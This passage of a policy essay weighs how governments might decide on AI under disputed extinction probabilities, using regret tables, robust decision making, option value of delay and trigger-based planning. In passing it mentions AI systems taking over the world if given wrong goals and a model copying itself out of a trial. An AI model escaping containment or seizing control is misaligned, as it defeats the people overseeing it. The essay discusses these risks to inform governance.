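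Weitzman accepted that putting a finite value on survival makes the answer finite, though he warned that the answer then depends heavily on the value chosen. In the case of AI, if each life is valued at $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth only $10 a person, so very small probabilities don't dominate the calculation. They can dominate it if future people count as much as living ones. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which requires at least ten million billion future lives to be at stake. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt very uneasy about politicians taking such a figure literally.

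Extreme benefits can dominate in the same way. When Jones sets γ at 1 and lets AI produce infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in his model. He finds this unappealing and prefers higher values of γ partly because they cap the benefit. Someone who caps the possible gains from AI but not the possible losses, or the reverse, has largely decided the answer before choosing any probabilities.

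### Which answers depend on the probability?

The table applies three estimates of the risk to the same decisions. The first two come from the tournament, and the third is the median answer from AI researchers in the 2024 survey, which also covered outcomes short of extinction.

| Decision | Limit or break-even risk | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept AI for 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | yes | yes | no |
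| Accept AI for 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | yes | no | no |
| The same, if AI also halves the death rate | 26.5% | yes | yes | yes |
| Launch without delay, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (Bostrom, years of life only) | 19% | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay $1,000 a person to remove a tenth of the risk | 0.1% | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay $1,000 a person to remove a hundredth of the risk | 1% | no | yes | yes |

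Whether to accept AI for the sake of growth alone depends on the probability, and so does whether to buy safety measures that are expensive for what they achieve. Better forecasts would help an official a lot with either choice, but they would help little in deciding whether to buy a cheap measure that removes a tenth of the risk, because every estimate in the table already supports buying it.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about values. Two people who both put the risk at 3% can disagree about γ, about whether a longer life for some makes up for a chance of death for all, and about how much people not yet born should count. Someone who gives future people full weight and doesn't expect AI to lengthen lives could reject even the 0.38% risk. Häggström's demand for consent would apply at any of these probabilities.

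Some of the answers also depend on facts about AI other than the chance of extinction. In the third row of the table, the answers at 3% and 10% would change to no if AI didn't lengthen lives. In the fourth, the answer at 10% would change to no if safety research could halve the risk each year, because the limit would then fall to about 3.4% and a delay would be worthwhile. Forecasters have argued for years over whether the chance of extinction is nearer 0.4% or 3%, but have said much less about how far AI could lengthen lives or how fast research could make it safer.

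## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

An official whose advisers disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can't complete an expected-value calculation, but may still be able to choose a policy. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making for such cases around 2000. Analysts usually forecast future conditions, pick the best policy for them and then check how much the choice depends on the forecast. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, calls this "predict then act" and reverses the order. He starts with a plan and looks for conditions that would make it fail. People who disagree about how likely those conditions are may still agree on a plan that copes with them.

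### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* explains the method with the example of building flood walls. With some details filled in, a town would go through these steps:

1. Residents and officials list the walls they could build, what they want (few floods, low cost) and what they don't know, such as future rainfall and how many houses people will build near the river.
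2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model thousands of times, using a different combination of the unknowns each time. Each combination is one future, and nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. A search program finds the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it works.
4. The town designs a plan that copes better with those conditions, such as a low wall with foundations strong enough to carry a higher one, and tests it in the same way.
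5. The town picks signposts, which are measurements that would warn it that its plan is heading for failure, and decides what it will do if they appear.

Lempert calls the third step scenario discovery. Suppose a plan fails in 400 of 2,000 futures. The program finds that 240 of those failures are among the 300 futures in which rainfall rises by a fifth and people build on the flood plain. The plan therefore fails in 80% of the futures that meet these two conditions, and they cover 60% of all its failures. Planners want both figures to be high and the conditions to be few enough for people to understand. They get their scenarios from a particular plan's weaknesses, while the British officials who wrote AI scenarios chose their extremes in advance.

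Lempert and colleagues tested the Sacramento region's 2016 transport plan in this way. Planners wanted it to improve mobility and fairness and cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. Whether it met all its goals depended mainly on the fuel efficiency of cars and on how strongly people's driving responded to economic growth and to the cost of driving. Fuel efficiency would make a good signpost, because planners can measure it every year.

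The method can also help people who disagree about values. Lempert and a colleague imagined a town beside a clean lake, where new development would bring both income and pollution. They found good policies for three groups with different outlooks, then measured how badly each group would rate the results of the others' policies. They used these ratings to look for a compromise, such as regulating pollution at a constant level until development became clean enough.

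### A carbon tax in 1,611 futures

In an early study completed in 2000, David Robalino and Lempert asked whether a government that taxes carbon should also subsidise energy-saving technology. They modelled many different energy users, whose choices affected the economy and each other, and compared a tax, a subsidy and both together. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes the study in detail.

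Robalino and Lempert gave each unknown a plausible range, which produced far too many combinations to test. They used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations to represent the rest. They then found the five unknowns that mattered most to the choice of policy, varied those and held the others at their averages. In each future they measured a policy's regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy for that future.

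Combining the tax with a subsidy could work better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either the new technology became more economical as more people used it or people learned about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert then considered probabilities, and found that the combination was better when severe climate damage and the spread of technology in these ways each had at least a moderate chance of happening. A minister who wanted only the tax could see what she would have to believe about those chances to justify her choice, though the answer would still depend on the model.

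### Three policies for AI

The same approach works on a small scale. The payoffs in the table below are invented. In the first future, AI spreads slowly. In the second, it advances quickly and does a great deal of good. In the third, it advances quickly and does serious harm. Under staged release, companies give each new model to a few testers and widen access as evidence of its safety comes in.

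| Policy | Slow diffusion | Fast benefit | Fast harm | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 10 | 100 | −200 | 200 |
| Staged release | 8 | 75 | −20 | 25 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Staged release falls short of the best policy by 2 in the first future, 25 in the second and 20 in the third, so its worst regret is 25. Unrestricted development could leave people 200 worse off than a halt, and a halt could deprive them of 100 in benefits. An official who wants to minimize her worst regret chooses staged release, without using any probabilities.

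Now suppose everyone agrees that slow diffusion has a 30% chance but not on the chance of fast harm, p. Fast benefit then has a chance of 0.7 − p, and the expected values are

unrestricted development: 73 − 300p
staged release: 54.9 − 95p
halt: 0

Staged release has the highest expected value whenever p, the chance of fast harm, is between about 9% and 58%. Two advisers who put p at 10% and 50% should both recommend it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. An adviser who puts p at 3% should prefer unrestricted development. To choose between these three advisers' recommendations, the official needs to judge only whether p is above 9%, which is much easier than estimating it exactly. She doesn't need everyone to agree on the 30% chance of slow diffusion either. If p is between about 12% and 37%, staged release is still best for any chance of slow diffusion from zero to 60%.

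### How much depends on the analyst's choices?

An analyst who avoids choosing probabilities still has to choose the futures and payoffs, and those choices can determine the answer. The −20 in the table is based on testers catching most of the danger. If staged release lost 120 in the fast-harm future, its worst regret would be 120, and a halt would have the lowest worst regret. The range of probabilities over which staged release has the highest expected value would also shrink to between 17% and 28%. The advisers would then have to argue about how well staged release works, though tests of real releases could help settle that.

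The list of futures matters as much. Removing fast harm from the list would leave unrestricted development with no regret, while adding a fourth future, in which a rival country builds dangerous AI during the halt, could make a halt look far worse.

An official who minimises her worst regret also ignores how likely each future is. Even if everyone agreed that the chance of fast harm was one in a million, she would still choose staged release and give up about 18 points of expected value.

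Adding an option that the official won't take can even change her choice. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme of defence against AI, with outcomes valued at −50, −50 and 120 in the three futures. The best possible result under fast harm is now 120, so the worst regret rises to 140 for staged release and 120 for a halt. The programme's own worst regret is 150. To minimise her worst regret, the official should now switch from staged release to a halt, although nothing about either has changed. Their expected values stay the same, so a good check on a choice based on regret is whether it still has the highest expected value across a range of probabilities.

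Caution can also do harm that is easy to leave out of a table. Sarma and colleagues warn that rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone knowing what was missed. They add that people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. Patents are only a rough measure of useful invention, but the fall shows that even the prospect of stricter rules can change what companies develop.

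### Is it sensible to aim for good enough?

Researchers who use Robust Decision Making often recommend instead choosing the option that gives a satisfactory result across the widest range of futures or probabilities, a rule Mogensen and Thorstad call robust satisficing. The reason for settling for a satisfactory result is that a policy that is best under one guess at the probabilities may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. The philosopher John Broome, by contrast, advises governments to make their best guess and maximise expected value.

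Another cautious rule is to judge each option only by the least favourable probabilities in the range. In the AI example, if the chance of fast harm could be anything from zero to 70%, the official would choose a halt under this rule. Mogensen and Thorstad object that it gives the most extreme estimate too much weight, since the official would ignore every moderate one.

Robust satisficing has been compared to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 40% of voters want a carbon tax and 60% want a tax combined with a subsidy. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each. Under approval voting, most of them would vote for both versions and the tax would lose. An official who treats each plausible set of probabilities as a voter, and picks the option that ranks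 first under the most sets, can make the same mistake and reject two similar policies because they split the vote.

But someone still has to decide what counts as satisfactory. The table applies three minimum standards to the AI example, with slow diffusion at 30%.

| Lowest acceptable expected value | Unrestricted development is acceptable if the chance of fast harm is | Staged release | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
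| 0 | up to 24% | up to 58% | always |
| 20 | up to 18% | up to 37% | never |
| 50 | up to 8% | up to 5% | never |

Each standard favours a different policy. An official who only wants to avoid an expected loss should halt development, one who needs at least 20 should choose staged release, and one who insists on 50 should leave it unrestricted. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the research on where to set the standard, so an official would benefit from trying several.

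Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether robust satisficing brings probabilities in "via the back door". Saying that a policy works in most futures requires counting them, and counting them equally looks like treating them as equally likely. They think there may be an answer when analysts count sets of probabilities instead of futures. On one view, poor evidence justifies only a range of these sets, so no single set is correct, and the share of sets that favour a policy isn't the chance that the policy is right. They admit that this answer doesn't work when analysts count futures, which is more common, because exactly one future will happen. If a policy succeeds in 80% of simulated futures, readers shouldn't take that as an 80% chance of success.

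Supporters also cannot point to results over several decades, because the method is too new. Existing studies look at how people use the tools and what they think of them. The case for using the method over long horizons therefore depends on argument, as does the case for many of the forecasts it is meant to replace.

### When it pays to wait

Staged release does well in the example partly because officials can change course. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be undone, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, provided that people will learn something in the meantime. Suppose a new AI system has a 70% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 30% chance of causing a loss of 200, and a year's delay reduces the gain to 90. (These numbers are also invented.)

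| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, when harm is permanent | 10 |
| Wait a year and find out for certain whether it is harmful | 63 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing and release it | 3 |
| Release now, when people can stop the harm after losing 20 | 64 |

Waiting a year to test the system is very valuable if the harm is permanent and the tests detect it, but a waste if the tests provide no new information. If people can stop the harm early, releasing the system now is about as good as waiting for a perfect answer. If the tests never reject a safe system, they need to catch only about 12% of harmful ones to make the year's delay worthwhile.

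*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that adopts a new technology while people learn how dangerous it is. In the model, adoption should start slowly and speed up later, but companies adopt too fast because other people bear part of any damage. The published version adds that a single rule for every industry would help but usually wouldn't be enough, so the right pace may differ between industries.

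Their most surprising result is that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. If the damage it could do is large and grows with its productivity, rapid improvement could soon make it much more harmful. The result depends on that assumption. A model that is twice as good at programming could plausibly do twice the damage in a cyberattack, but a translation tool probably doesn't become more dangerous at the same rate as it improves.

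Delay is less useful if people discover harms mainly by using the technology. Another year in the developer's offices might not have revealed how often the sepsis tool missed cases. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an essay by Gans in Project Syndicate, therefore proposes small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. This is a good argument for a medical tool used on one ward, but not for a model that could copy itself out of the experiment, because even a small trial of such a model might do permanent damage.

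The value of the year or two that Amodei wants therefore depends on how researchers would use it. The pause would resemble the second row of the table if they ran tests that could change the decision, and the third if it only delayed the launch.

### Attaching actions to triggers

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios to plan for. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Sarma and colleagues recommend some measures regardless of when AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models. They consider others, such as strict safety rules in the near future, sensible only if AGI is likely to come soon.

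The evidence that should prompt action depends on the policy. Governments should base security measures on what models can do in pre-release tests, such as help design a dangerous pathogen. They can wait for measured changes in jobs and pay before expanding help for displaced workers. But they need to pass the laws and build the training programmes years earlier, or the help will arrive after people have lost their jobs.

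One of the review's triggers for abandoning the assumption of slow progress is that AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The two figures measure different things, so 26% does not mean that the trigger is half met. Anthropic's figure covers one company, people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Automating many small tasks could also meet the trigger while people still led nearly every project.

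The pace of change is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's figure would pass 50% around February 2027 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or by about October 2026 if it followed an S-curve that started at 1% in February 2026. A government that checked the figure once a year could miss most of the change, which supports the review's suggestion that annual assessments may be too slow.

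Sarma and colleagues warn against letting triggers set off an automatic response. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, yet policy didn't change dramatically after any of these events. They conclude that people will always dispute what a milestone means. But governments may also have done little because nobody had agreed beforehand what they would do. Governments could compromise by making the review automatic and leaving the response open, for example by requiring a public decision within 30 days.

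### Triggers that come too late

A trigger is useful only if there is time to act on it. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare its defences against AI cyberattacks, and the danger becomes serious when METR's time horizon reaches a certain length. On METR's slower trend, the government has to start preparing when the horizon is a little over a quarter of that length. On the faster trend, it has to start at about a seventeenth. A trigger that early may well be a false alarm, since progress could stop before the danger arrives. It therefore makes sense to tie cheap preparations to early triggers and costly restrictions to later ones. This approach still fails if companies reach the dangerous level in secret or if capabilities jump.

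In *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive probably won't clear up until it is almost here, when there will be time only for hasty responses. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if they had the wrong goals, and that double the pace of science and technology. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive in three to a hundred years. He thinks people should plan for the whole range, because well-informed experts disagree and many are very unsure themselves.

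Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show how much uncertainty is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single date. The forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. A minister also shouldn't simply pick the date she likes best. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

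He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting slower projects. A book might take five years to have much effect. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book would keep about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Founding an organisation or a field of research can take longer still, but the benefits may grow for decades.

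A commenter on *Broad timelines* agrees that the dates are very uncertain but thinks most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years at about 25%. He also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that most work done to prepare for it would still be useful if AI came late. That last point depends on the project. A government that trains staff to test dangerous models will need them whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. But rules written around today's leading companies could be useless by 2035, when Ord thinks different companies, and perhaps a different country, may be in the lead.
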